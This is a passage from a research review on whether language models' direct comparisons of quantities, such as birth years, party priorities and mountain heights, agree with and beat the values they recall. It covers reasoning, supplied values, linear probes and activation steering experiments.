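In the earlier calculation with a standard deviation of 5 years, a model that gives the exact birth year about 8% of the time correctly orders 99.8% of pairs of people born 20 years apart, but only 56% of pairs born one year apart. The advantage of comparisons over exact recall therefore depends mostly on which pairs a researcher chooses.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged which of two tasks takes longer. On randomly selected pairs, they were almost always right. On 26 hard pairs, their accuracy was between 46% and 58%. Some of these pairs differed in duration by less than 5%, such as two coding tasks that took 5.63 and 5.69 seconds. In others, the task labelled harder took less time, so a model that judged duration by difficulty would choose wrongly.

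### Party priorities in Japan and South Korea

Attia and Chudziak provide the most detailed measurement of comparisons that are more accurate than exact recall. They used the Manifesto Project, a database in which trained coders assign each statement in a party's election manifesto to a policy category. It gives the percentage of each manifesto that falls in each category, so it measures how much a party wrote about an issue, not which side it took.

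The study covers ten issues, including environmental protection, the military and the welfare state, and the four largest parties from each of two elections, Japan's in 2021 and South Korea's in 2020. The percentages are sorted into four levels, with cutoffs at 1%, 5% and 10%. Seven models, most released in 2024 or 2025, answered 80 questions about one party's emphasis on one issue and 20 questions comparing a country's four parties. The results exclude "Economic Goals", the category with the misleading name.

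| Task | Models | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party on the right level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level of the right one | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models did much better than a constant answer when they compared parties, but worse than a constant answer when they placed a single party. The best constant answer for exact placement is always that the issue is not a stated priority.

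The baseline for comparisons is weak, though, because it always names the same party, which belongs to one of the two countries and is therefore always wrong for the other. A random pick among the four parties would score 25%, more than the baseline's 22.2%. That 22.2% means the most frequent winner ranks first in 4 of the 18 combinations of country and issue. In the other country, the most frequent winner must rank first on three or four of the nine issues, so a guess that named one fixed party for each country would score 39% or 44%. The models' 58.1% is still better, but by much less than the factor of 2.6 that Attia and Chudziak report.

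The way they scored refusals also favours the comparisons. Models could answer "unknown" when placing a party, which counted as not correct, whereas the answer line for comparisons asked only for party names. Claude Sonnet's placement score was 20.8%, but it declined 54% of the questions and was exactly right on 45% of those it answered. Without refusals, the figure for all seven models rises from 22.4% to 26%, which is still below the constant answer. (The questions that models declined were probably harder than the rest, so neither figure is a fair estimate of what they know.)

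Accuracy on comparisons depended on how much the parties differed. On the six issues where emphasis differed clearly between parties, the models named the party with the most emphasis 69.6% of the time. On the three issues where all the parties gave about the same emphasis, they did so 34.2% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Placement was poor on both kinds of issue, at 21.9% and 23.6% respectively.

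Most of the placement errors overstated an issue's priority. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, but it was one in only 33.7%. Raising every party by one level makes every placement wrong without changing the order. For example, a model that recalls true levels of 0, 1, 1 and 2 as 1, 2, 2 and 3 still ranks the right party highest.

The models may still know the levels despite this pattern. The questions used phrases such as "a minor mention" and "a core priority", while the answer key used percentages. A model could know roughly how much a party wrote about the environment and still choose a different phrase from the one the cutoffs imply. Attia and Chudziak accept that the models may have failed to express a belief on this scale, even though they placed parties almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the right levels.

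To test whether the comparisons also beat the implied order, Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels each model had given them. In 36 cases, a single party ranked highest, and it was the right one 52.8% of the time. The models' direct comparisons were right 60.0% of the time on the same questions. The recalled levels were exactly right only 24.3% of the time, so they contained much more information about the order than their accuracy suggests.

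The 7-percentage-point difference between the direct comparisons and those implied by the recalled values could easily be due to chance. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, a 95% confidence interval for the direct comparisons' advantage runs from −16 to +30 points. The study shows that direct comparisons were correct more often than recalled values were exactly right, but it doesn't establish whether direct comparisons are more accurate than implied ones.

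### How dropped cases, ties and answer extraction change agreement

On which party stresses an issue most, the models' direct comparisons agreed with their own placements in 86.2% of 80 cases (95% confidence interval 77% to 92%). On which party stresses it least, agreement was 77.5% (67% to 85%). The models were also less accurate at naming the party that stresses an issue least, and noisier knowledge would lower both accuracy and agreement.

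The 80 cases are a subset of the 126 possible combinations of seven models, two countries and nine issues. Dropping cases in which a model placed fewer than two parties or put them all at the same level is reasonable, since such placements imply no order, but it removes more than a third of the total. Agreement on the highest party would fall to 55% if all the dropped cases were counted as mismatches and rise to 91% if they were all counted as matches.

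Ties for the highest level matter more. A single party had the highest level in only 36 of the 80 cases, so at least 44 had a tie between two or more parties. Naming any of the tied parties counted as a match, so a model that named one of the four parties at random would match a two-way tie half the time and a three-way tie three quarters of the time. Over all 80 cases, its agreement rate would be about 39% to 53% if it had placed every party.

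The agreement rate in cases where only one answer would count is therefore uncertain. Of the 80 cases, 11 were mismatches. If all 36 cases with a single top party are among the 80, agreement on them could range from 69%, if they include every mismatch, to 100%, if they include none. Attia and Chudziak could narrow this range by reporting agreement separately for cases with and without ties.

These figures also depend on the tagged line at the end of each reply. When a program had to find the verdicts in prose instead, measured agreement fell to 58.0% for the highest party and 64.0% for the lowest. Placement accuracy only fell from 22.4% to 20.7%, so the models' knowledge was probably no worse without the tagged line.

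A check with known answers supports this. When the prompt contained the correct levels, the program recovered the right level 95.6% of the time from the tagged line but only 72.3% of the time from prose. An implied order depends on up to four placements. If the program reads each one correctly three times in four and errors are independent, it reads all four correctly only about a third of the time. Some of these errors don't change which party ranks first, but enough do to make a consistent model look inconsistent.

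### What would show that comparisons beat the implied order

When a model's comparison of two things contradicts the order implied by its recalled values, one of the two must be right, as long as neither the true nor the recalled values are tied. Comparisons are therefore more accurate overall than the implied orders only if they are right in more than half of these contradictions. With 200 independent contradictions, about 115 comparisons would need to be correct to make chance an unlikely explanation.

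In one example from Lehmann and colleagues, Qwen3-32B recalled heights of 2,160 m for Mount Davis and 1,686 m for Grand Colombier. The real heights are 979 m and 1,534 m, so the recalled values give the wrong order. When asked which mountain is lower and allowed to reason first, the model correctly chose Mount Davis. Such examples are easy to find but are weak evidence of a general pattern. For all ten of their models, the order implied by the recalled values was correct more often on average than the direct comparison, so the recalled values were right in most contradictions.

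In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons of country populations seem to have been at least as accurate as the values it recalled. This result comes closest to a counterexample, but it covers only one model and one list, and combining many comparisons into a list can correct individual mistakes.

Studies of event dates do not provide a clear case either. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked GPT-4.1 for the years of events from Wikipedia timelines and discarded the events it misdated. They kept 100 events, one for each year of the twentieth century, and asked the model to put random selections in order. It ordered all 20 pairs correctly, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

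This filter makes the implied order perfect, so the model's own ordering could match it but not beat it, and on longer lists it was worse. GPT-4.1 put only 45% of five-event lists in exactly the right order. Its average Kendall's tau was 0.88 for ten events and 0.66 for 100, which means about 6% and 17% of pairs were in the wrong order. To test whether comparisons can beat the implied order, researchers would have to include events whose years the model gets wrong.

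Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, tested six models on events from 1750 to 2023, without filtering by what the models knew. The models dated events reasonably well but had difficulty ordering them. This suggests that their comparisons were less accurate than the order implied by their recalled dates, but Wallat and colleagues did not calculate that order. Some of the 3,000 pairs were of events from the same year, so even perfect recall of the years would not be enough to order them. The models' accuracy on dates fell by 27% to 75% when they had to give the exact day.

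### Memorized comparisons and helpful cues

A model could order two things correctly because its training text compares them, even if it has never learned their values. Attia and Chudziak suggest this for political parties. Writers often say that one party cares more about welfare than another, but they rarely give the percentage of each party's manifesto devoted to welfare.

For most other attributes, direct memorization can explain only a small share of comparisons. A list of 1,000 rivers contains 499,500 pairs, and Lehmann and colleagues expect memorization to have a negligible effect on their results because most of their pairs are not compared anywhere on the Web. Researchers can test this on models with public training text by counting how often the two names in each pair appear together. If memorized sentences explain the higher accuracy, comparisons should be more accurate than the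 order implied by the recalled values for pairs that often appear together, but not for pairs that never do. Chan and colleagues included such counts in their preliminary attempts to predict models' choices, but their predictions were best when they used only frequency, position and the true values.

Comparisons can also be more accurate than recalled values when they rely on cues such as popularity. If the populations a model recalls order only 60% of country pairs correctly, always choosing the more popular country would be better, since it is right 68% of the time in Lehmann and colleagues' data. The comparisons would then be more accurate only because popular countries tend to have larger populations.

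Early in training, a model's comparisons may be more accurate than the values it recalls. In Chan and colleagues' training text, a country's number of mentions and its area had a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. After 17 billion tokens, OLMo 2 13B answered 68% of country-area questions correctly, long before the true areas became the best predictor of its choices. Chan and colleagues did not ask the model for the areas themselves, but if its recalled areas were still poor at that point, its comparisons would have been more accurate than the order those areas implied.

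The simplest way for a model to rely on frequency is to give the more frequent name whatever the question asks. Asking for both the larger and the smaller country in each pair would expose this, because the model would score 50% over the two questions. At the earliest saved checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices on eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

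A model that infers size from fame would pass that test, because it would choose the more famous country as the larger and the less famous as the smaller. To detect this, researchers need pairs in which the less famous thing is larger. If fame is the whole explanation, the model's comparisons on these pairs should be less accurate than the order implied by its recalled values.

### Stored values that a direct question misses

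A model can also fail to retrieve a stored value when asked to recall it. If the model uses that value when asked for a comparison, the comparison will be more accurate than the order implied by the recalled values.

Calderon and colleagues found that such failures of retrieval are common. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using two prompts to check whether a model had stored a fact. The first gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue. The second replaced the final sentence of that text with a question. The researchers counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable responses to either prompt.

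By this measure, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. A fact counted as recalled only if the model answered four questions about it correctly, and two of those ran in the reverse direction, so some of these failures involved only reverse questions. For example, an ordinary question might be where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse would be which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% in the ordinary direction and 74% in reverse.

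The models did better when they only had to recognize an answer. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than ordinary ones. The models had evidently stored the link between the two things but could not always produce the answer.

Retrieval failed most often for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and could recall 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least visited fifth, it had stored 94.5% and could recall 63.3% of those. If comparisons can use values the model can't recall when asked directly, their advantage should be largest for little-known people and places.

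Calderon and colleagues did not test comparisons, so it is unknown whether naming two people in one question helps a model retrieve their birth years. A comparison question lacks the surrounding text that helped in their experiments and could make retrieval harder.

Their method suggests a direct test. A researcher would collect pairs that the model's answers to direct questions put in the wrong order, then ask for each value again after a passage from the relevant article that stops before the value. If the model's comparisons match the newly recalled values, stored values could explain why the comparisons are more accurate than the original answers. If the new values are still wrong but the comparisons are right, the model must be using something else. Written reasoning is another way to retrieve the values, since it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning-trained models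 had failed to recall directly.

Attia and Chudziak argue that this kind of failure does not explain their result. Both of their questions listed the possible answers, either four levels or four parties, so the models only had to recognize the right one. This is a fair argument that difficulty producing an answer was not the cause, but the models may still have understood the levels differently.

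A comparison could also be more accurate than the order implied by the recalled values if the model combines several stored facts about each value. In the earlier calculation, combining facts raised accuracy from 76% to 92%. Researchers could look for this by asking the model about related facts separately, such as a person's age when they won a prize. If birth years estimated by combining these answers order pairs more accurately than the directly recalled birth years, the model may be combining facts when it compares.

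### An order learned from comparisons alone

Finally, a model could learn a complete order without learning any values. For example, if it learns that Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, it could infer that Alice is taller than Carol without knowing anyone's height.

In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained very small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They had one layer and about 50,000 parameters. Singh put 10, 15 or 20 invented items in a hidden order, trained the models only on comparisons between neighbours, and tested them on pairs further apart. At their best, the models could correctly order pairs they had never seen compared.

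Singh explains this with a simple calculation. Suppose the model gives each of N items a score, and training requires each score to be at least γ higher than the one before. A training setting called weight decay also keeps the model's internal numbers small. The scores that meet the requirement with the smallest sum of squares are equally spaced around zero:

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2), for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

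With five items and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The first and last scores differ by 4, although training included no comparison between those two items. Learning to separate neighbouring items is therefore enough to put all five in order.

The trained models looked much like this. With 15 items, the items' positions along the main direction of variation in their internal vectors correlated at 0.96 with their true ranks. The models were also more confident about pairs further apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments. The items did not line up in models trained without weight decay.

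This may not apply to language models. The ability was temporary, and accuracy on unseen pairs declined with further training. Singh reports results from the point where that accuracy was highest. Singh also found signs of order in how Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model, represents digits and size words, but did not test how that order arose or whether the model uses it to make comparisons.

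Chan and colleagues' 163-million-parameter models are a more realistic example. They learned to order countries by area, including pairs left out of training, from added sentences that didn't state any areas.

Even so, learning an order from comparisons would not necessarily make a model's comparisons more accurate than the order its recalled values imply. A model with no stored birth years could answer "When was Boyd born?" by turning Boyd's position in the order into a plausible year. The years could all be wrong but still put people in the same order as the comparisons. This would fit Attia and Chudziak's results, in which the levels were mostly wrong but implied an order about as accurate as the direct comparisons.

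Comparisons would have an advantage only if the model did not use the learned order when recalling values, or used it less reliably. Researchers could test this by training models like Chan and colleagues' and asking each one both to compare the countries and to give their areas. A clear demonstration, which is still missing, would require the recalled areas to give the wrong order for many pairs that the model compared correctly. The advantage would also have to remain on pairs that the added sentences never compared and for which relying on frequency would give the wrong order.

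## What happens when values are written out, supplied or altered

A model's comparison can contradict its recalled values because the model retrieves different values when comparing, compares the values incorrectly, or doesn't use them at all. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by counting contradictions, but they can by changing the conditions. They have let models write out their reasoning, put the values in the prompt, and altered the values inside the network.

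If a model's errors come from retrieval, its comparison should fit the values it writes down, even if it gives different ones when asked separately. If the errors come from the comparing step, they should remain when both values are in the prompt. If the model doesn't use the values it recalls, altering them inside the network should not change the comparison.

### Written reasoning

Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison questions on the three Qwen3 models with written reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 tokens per reply. Comparison accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and the agreement rate rose by almost as much. A model that recalled both values and compared them should have come close to 100% agreement, apart from noise in recall, but none of the three did.

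The models also relied less on surface cues. In the 8B and 32B models, the effects of name order, popularity and word association became negligible. In the 1.7B model, name order had less effect but still often determined the answer.

The similar rises in accuracy and agreement reveal which pairs improved. The recalled values came from the earlier prompts without reasoning, so implied accuracy (n) stayed the same. In the formula a = 1 − c − n + 2r, if n is fixed and both a and c rise by 7 points, then r, the share of pairs for which both answers are right, must also rise by 7 points. The whole net gain was therefore on pairs that the recalled values already put in the right order. On the other pairs, the models did about as well as before. (This ignores pairs that dropped out because the model ran out of tokens.)

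Two opposite effects could have cancelled out on those other pairs. Following its recalled values more closely would make a model get more of these pairs wrong, but finding better values as it reasoned would offset that. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly changes what the model follows, not the quality of its values. But they did not ask the recall questions with reasoning turned on, so they could not have detected an improvement in the values.

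The paper includes three examples of written reasoning. In all three, the separately recalled values give the wrong order, but the model's final answer is right.

| Question | Recalled separately | Written in the reasoning | True values | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which mountain is lower? | Mount Davis 2,160 m, Grand Colombier 1,686 m | 1,482 m, 1,547 m | 979 m, 1,534 m | Mount Davis |
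| Which chili pepper is milder? | Dragon's Breath 1,000,000, Trinidad Scorpion Butch T 1,400,000 | 2.5 million, 1.4 million | 2,480,000, 1,463,700 | Trinidad Scorpion Butch T |
| Which river is shorter? | Breg 120 km, Krka 76 km | 30 km, 70 km | 49 km, 73 km | Breg |

Grand Colombier is 474 m lower than Mount Davis according to the separately recalled elevations. In its reasoning, the model gives Mount Davis an elevation 678 m below the one it recalled earlier, and Mount Davis is now the lower of the two by 65 m. The model then answers "Mount Davis", which follows from the elevations it has just written. The scoring still counts this as a disagreement because it uses the separately recalled elevations. The peppers are a similar case, and the reasoning there also produced a far more accurate value for Dragon's Breath.

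In the river example, by contrast, the lengths may have had no influence on the answer. The model wrote that the Krka was a bit longer before it gave either length. After giving the lengths, it wrote that it might have them the wrong way round, and then gave the Krka's famous waterfalls as a reason that it was probably longer. Even the mountain example is not entirely clear, because the model wrote that Grand Colombier was higher before giving its elevation.

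Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning by hand and found many cases like the rivers, where the model seemed to use the numbers only to justify an answer it had already chosen. In other cases, the model answered without reasoning or reached the token limit before answering. The researchers did not count these cases, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement each kind explains.

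Researchers could find out by scoring each final answer twice, once against the separately recalled values and once against the values in the reasoning. In the three examples, none of the answers agree with the recalled values, and all three agree with the values in the reasoning. Researchers could also test whether the written values affect the answer by changing one partway through the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the model uses these values, its answer should change when the edit changes their order.

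### Why reasoning also changes recall

Written reasoning is an imperfect test of whether a model uses the values it recalls, because reasoning also affects which values it can recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning on and off in three models, including Qwen3-32B. Most of their questions asked for a single fact rather than a comparison, but reasoning still made the models more likely to answer correctly, especially over many attempts.

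Some of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Including the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to have used the extra tokens for further computation.

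Related facts helped too. When the researchers took the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt, the model got most of the benefit of reasoning without reasoning itself. But if the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts that models had not stored, a much smaller share than for stored facts. They conclude that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve facts they have stored. The higher accuracy of Qwen3's comparisons could therefore come partly from better retrieval. Repeating the comparison questions with meaningless filler would show how much of the gain requires writing the values down.

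Allen-Zhu and Li provide stronger evidence that writing the values matters, because they controlled what their models learned. Their small models had difficulty comparing invented people when answering directly. The models made these comparisons reliably only if they had learned to state both values first and did so when tested. Training on examples with written values did not improve the direct answers. Better recall didn't help either, so the difficulty was in retrieving and comparing two values without writing anything down, rather than in retrieving a single value.

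### Supplying the values

Attia and Chudziak removed the need for retrieval by supplying the values. Before each question about political parties, they added a short text that correctly stated how much each of the four parties emphasized that issue. They left the questions and the scoring unchanged.

| Measure | Without the levels | With the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact placement of one party | 22.4% | 95.6% |
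| Agreement on the party with the most emphasis | 86.2% of 80 cases | 96.8% of 63 cases |
| Agreement on the party with the least emphasis | 77.5% of 80 cases | 96.9% of 64 cases |

The two gains in agreement have p-values of 0.039 and 0.0006. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Attia and Chudziak report nine tests. If no effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

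They therefore applied the Holm correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. The p-value for the gain of the party with the least emphasis ranks fourth and is below its threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The p-value for the gain of the party with the most emphasis ranks sixth and misses its threshold of 0.0125. That gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

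The two conditions also cover different cases. On some issues, all four parties have the same true level. When the prompt gives the correct levels, a model's placements on these issues imply no order, so the case is excluded. Without the levels, models often placed the parties on different levels, so the case was counted. This probably explains why the number of cases fell from 80 to 63 or 64. Part of the gain in agreement may come from excluding these cases, where the parties differed little. Comparing agreement only on cases that appear in both conditions would remove this problem.

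### Why the gain does not prove that the values were missing

Supplying the right answer can correct several kinds of failure. Suppose someone knows that a river is 100 miles long but converts this to 60 km. Telling them that it is 161 km long will correct their answer, but that doesn't mean they didn't know the length. Similarly, the supplied levels would help models that had only misunderstood the four phrases, a possibility that Attia and Chudziak accept.

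Supplying the levels would also help a model that had stored them but could not retrieve them. Attia and Chudziak think this is unlikely, but the experiment with supplied levels does not test for it.

A more informative experiment would give the models the cutoffs of 1%, 5% and 10% without giving any party's level. A large improvement in placement would mean that the models had encoded more information than their answers showed but had misinterpreted the scale. Supplying the percentages without the cutoffs would test whether models can choose the right phrases when given the amounts. Attia and Chudziak suggest a finer scale of seven or eleven levels, which would show whether four levels were too coarse.

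The result is more informative about the comparing step. If the models had been unable to compare levels, they would have kept contradicting themselves when the levels were in the prompt. But the comparison was easy, since a model only had to find the highest or lowest of four labelled levels in a short text.

For attributes such as river length, researchers could put the values the model recalled into the comparison prompt, including the wrong ones. If the model's comparisons then nearly always matched those values, the model would be able to compare values correctly. The original contradictions would then have to arise because the model retrieved different values when comparing, or did not use the values it retrieved.

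### Comparing numbers in the prompt

Models can compare two numbers in the prompt almost perfectly if both are written the same way. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on such pairs. Years of birth are always written the same way, so when a model's comparison contradicts the birth years it recalls, an inability to compare numbers is unlikely to be the cause.

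Accuracy fell when one of the numbers was in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, scored 94% and 92%. Errors were most common when the numbers were close together.

Some of these errors came mostly from the worked example in the prompt, not from the numbers being compared. Each prompt contained one example, with the right answer either first or second. Llama 2 7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer, and it switched positions when the researchers reversed the example. This pattern disappeared when the prompt contained several examples whose answers alternated between positions. Even with five examples, though, the small models did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%.

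Yuchi and colleagues then tried to read the right answer from the models' internal activity, which consists of a long list of numbers for each token at each layer, or stage of computation. They trained a linear probe, which makes a prediction from a weighted sum of these numbers. The probe identified the larger of the two numbers being compared 94% to 99% of the time, far more often than the models did in their own answers.

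That doesn't necessarily mean the models had made the comparison. If the activity represents each number's size separately, the probe itself could be making the comparison, because a weighted sum can subtract one size from the other. Yuchi and colleagues partly address this with another set of probes that estimated each number's size. In four of the seven models, the probe trained to identify the larger number was much more accurate on close pairs than comparing these estimates. Those models had probably computed which number was larger but didn't output it as their answer.

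Fine-tuning on 8,000 examples corrected most of the errors, raising the seven models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Accuracy reached 95% when the training also rewarded internal activity from which a probe could read the right order.

Models also have difficulty with units. Sasaki and colleagues tested models that seemed to weigh number and unit as separate cues. Accuracy fell sharply when two quantities were nearly equal, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Errors were most common when one quantity had the larger number and the other had the larger unit.

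Differences in units or number format could affect comparisons of recalled values. A recall question usually specifies the unit, such as metres, but a comparison question such as "Which mountain is lower?" does not. In the Mount Davis example, the model first wrote both elevations in feet. If a model retrieves one length in miles and another in kilometres, or one population as "1.4 million" and another in full, it could compare them wrongly even if both values are correct. None of these studies tested this with recalled values.

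Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two two-digit numbers in a prompt. They identified these steps:

- The model represents the size of each number along a direction in its internal activity. For the first number, this happens by layer 13.
- In layer 14, the model copies the first number's size to the position of the second number, where it adds the two representations together.
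- Units in layers 14 and 15 compare the numbers, first within limited ranges and then overall.
- The model uses the result to choose the first or second number as its answer.

They tested this account by copying activity from one prompt into another. For example, when they copied activity from a prompt comparing 60 and 10 into one comparing 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activity carried over the result that the first number was larger, but not the number 60.

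At least one small model therefore has a working method for comparing numbers, but it may not use that method on birth years it recalls. For instance, if the model retrieved the years only after layer 15, it could not use this method to compare them.

### Altering the values inside the model

El-Shangiti and colleagues investigated this question by changing the internal activity at a person's name. Their method has three steps:

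1. They gave the model comparison questions and recorded its activity at the last token of each name.
2. They used partial least squares, a statistical method that finds directions in which the activity changes together with a known quantity, in this case birth year. Five such directions together explained more than 80% of the variation in birth years.
3. They shifted the activity at the second name along the most important direction and checked whether the model's answer changed.

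If h is the activity at the second name and v is the chosen direction, the shift replaces h with

h + αv/‖v‖,

where α sets the size of the shift and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The intended effect is to make the model treat someone born in 1985, for example, as if they had been born in 2020.

In Llama 3 8B, the shift changed many more answers about births and deaths than a shift in a random direction did, but only when applied in roughly the first half of the layers. For birth years, the result was similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In both, the effect ended around layer 16, soon after the layers in which Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 compares numbers. Qwen2.5 may compare recalled years in the same way, but the similar timing is only suggestive evidence.

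A larger problem is that El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer as a success, even when the answer should have stayed the same. Suppose the question is "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and the model correctly answers yes. Moving Messi's birth from 1987 to 2020 should leave the answer unchanged, while moving it to 1970 should change it to no. Their measure would count a change to no as a success in both cases. A better measure would require the answer to change when the shift reverses the order of the two birth years and to stay the same otherwise.

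The random direction is also a weak control, because it shows only that the chosen direction matters more than an arbitrary one. A direction that tracks another attribute of the person, such as fame, would be a stronger control. If shifting along that direction changed just as many answers, the effect would not be specific to birth year.

For latitude, the chosen direction was only slightly better than the random one. This may be because Llama 3 8B was barely better than guessing at comparing latitudes, even with the best wording. El-Shangiti and colleagues did not examine how much the results depend on the size of the shift. A very large shift could change answers just by disrupting the model.

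The experiment included only birth years that the model recalled correctly and comparisons that it answered correctly, so every comparison agreed with the recalled values. The results are therefore evidence that birth years can influence comparisons when the two agree, but they don't show what happens when the two conflict.

### A stricter test of altered birth years

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show why the direction of a change matters. They recorded Llama 2 7B's activity at the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and had the model complete the sentence "[name] was born in 19". They then replaced one person's activity along a chosen direction with another person's. If the direction carries the birth year, the model's predicted decade should change to the second person's.

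Ordinary linear regression gave a direction that accounted for about 93% of the variation in birth years among the people used to fit it. Swapping activity along that direction left the predicted decade typically 3.7 decades from the second person's, the same as with no swap. Adding a penalty on large weights to the regression gave a direction that accounted for only about 75% of the variation, but swapping along it reduced the error to 2.7 decades. Swapping along a direction chosen specifically for its effect on the prediction reduced it to 2.5. Being able to read a birth year from a model's activity is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that information there.

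This problem does not directly undermine the results for births and deaths, because El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether the direction they found affected the answers. Partial least squares is also less likely than ordinary regression to pick a direction the model doesn't use. But shifting along even the best direction in Llama 2 moved the predicted decade only part of the way, so a comparison that stays the same after a shift along one direction could still depend on the birth year.

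Emneby and colleagues altered what the model recalled, and El-Shangiti and colleagues altered its comparisons. To study disagreement between the two, researchers would have to make the same change in both kinds of prompt. They could shift one person's birth year, then ask for that year and for the comparison, including for pairs on which the model originally contradicted itself. If the recalled year changed but even large shifts never changed the comparison, the comparison probably would not depend on that value. If the recalled year changed and the comparison reversed at a consistent but wrong point, the model would be using the value along with something else, such as a bias toward the person named first.
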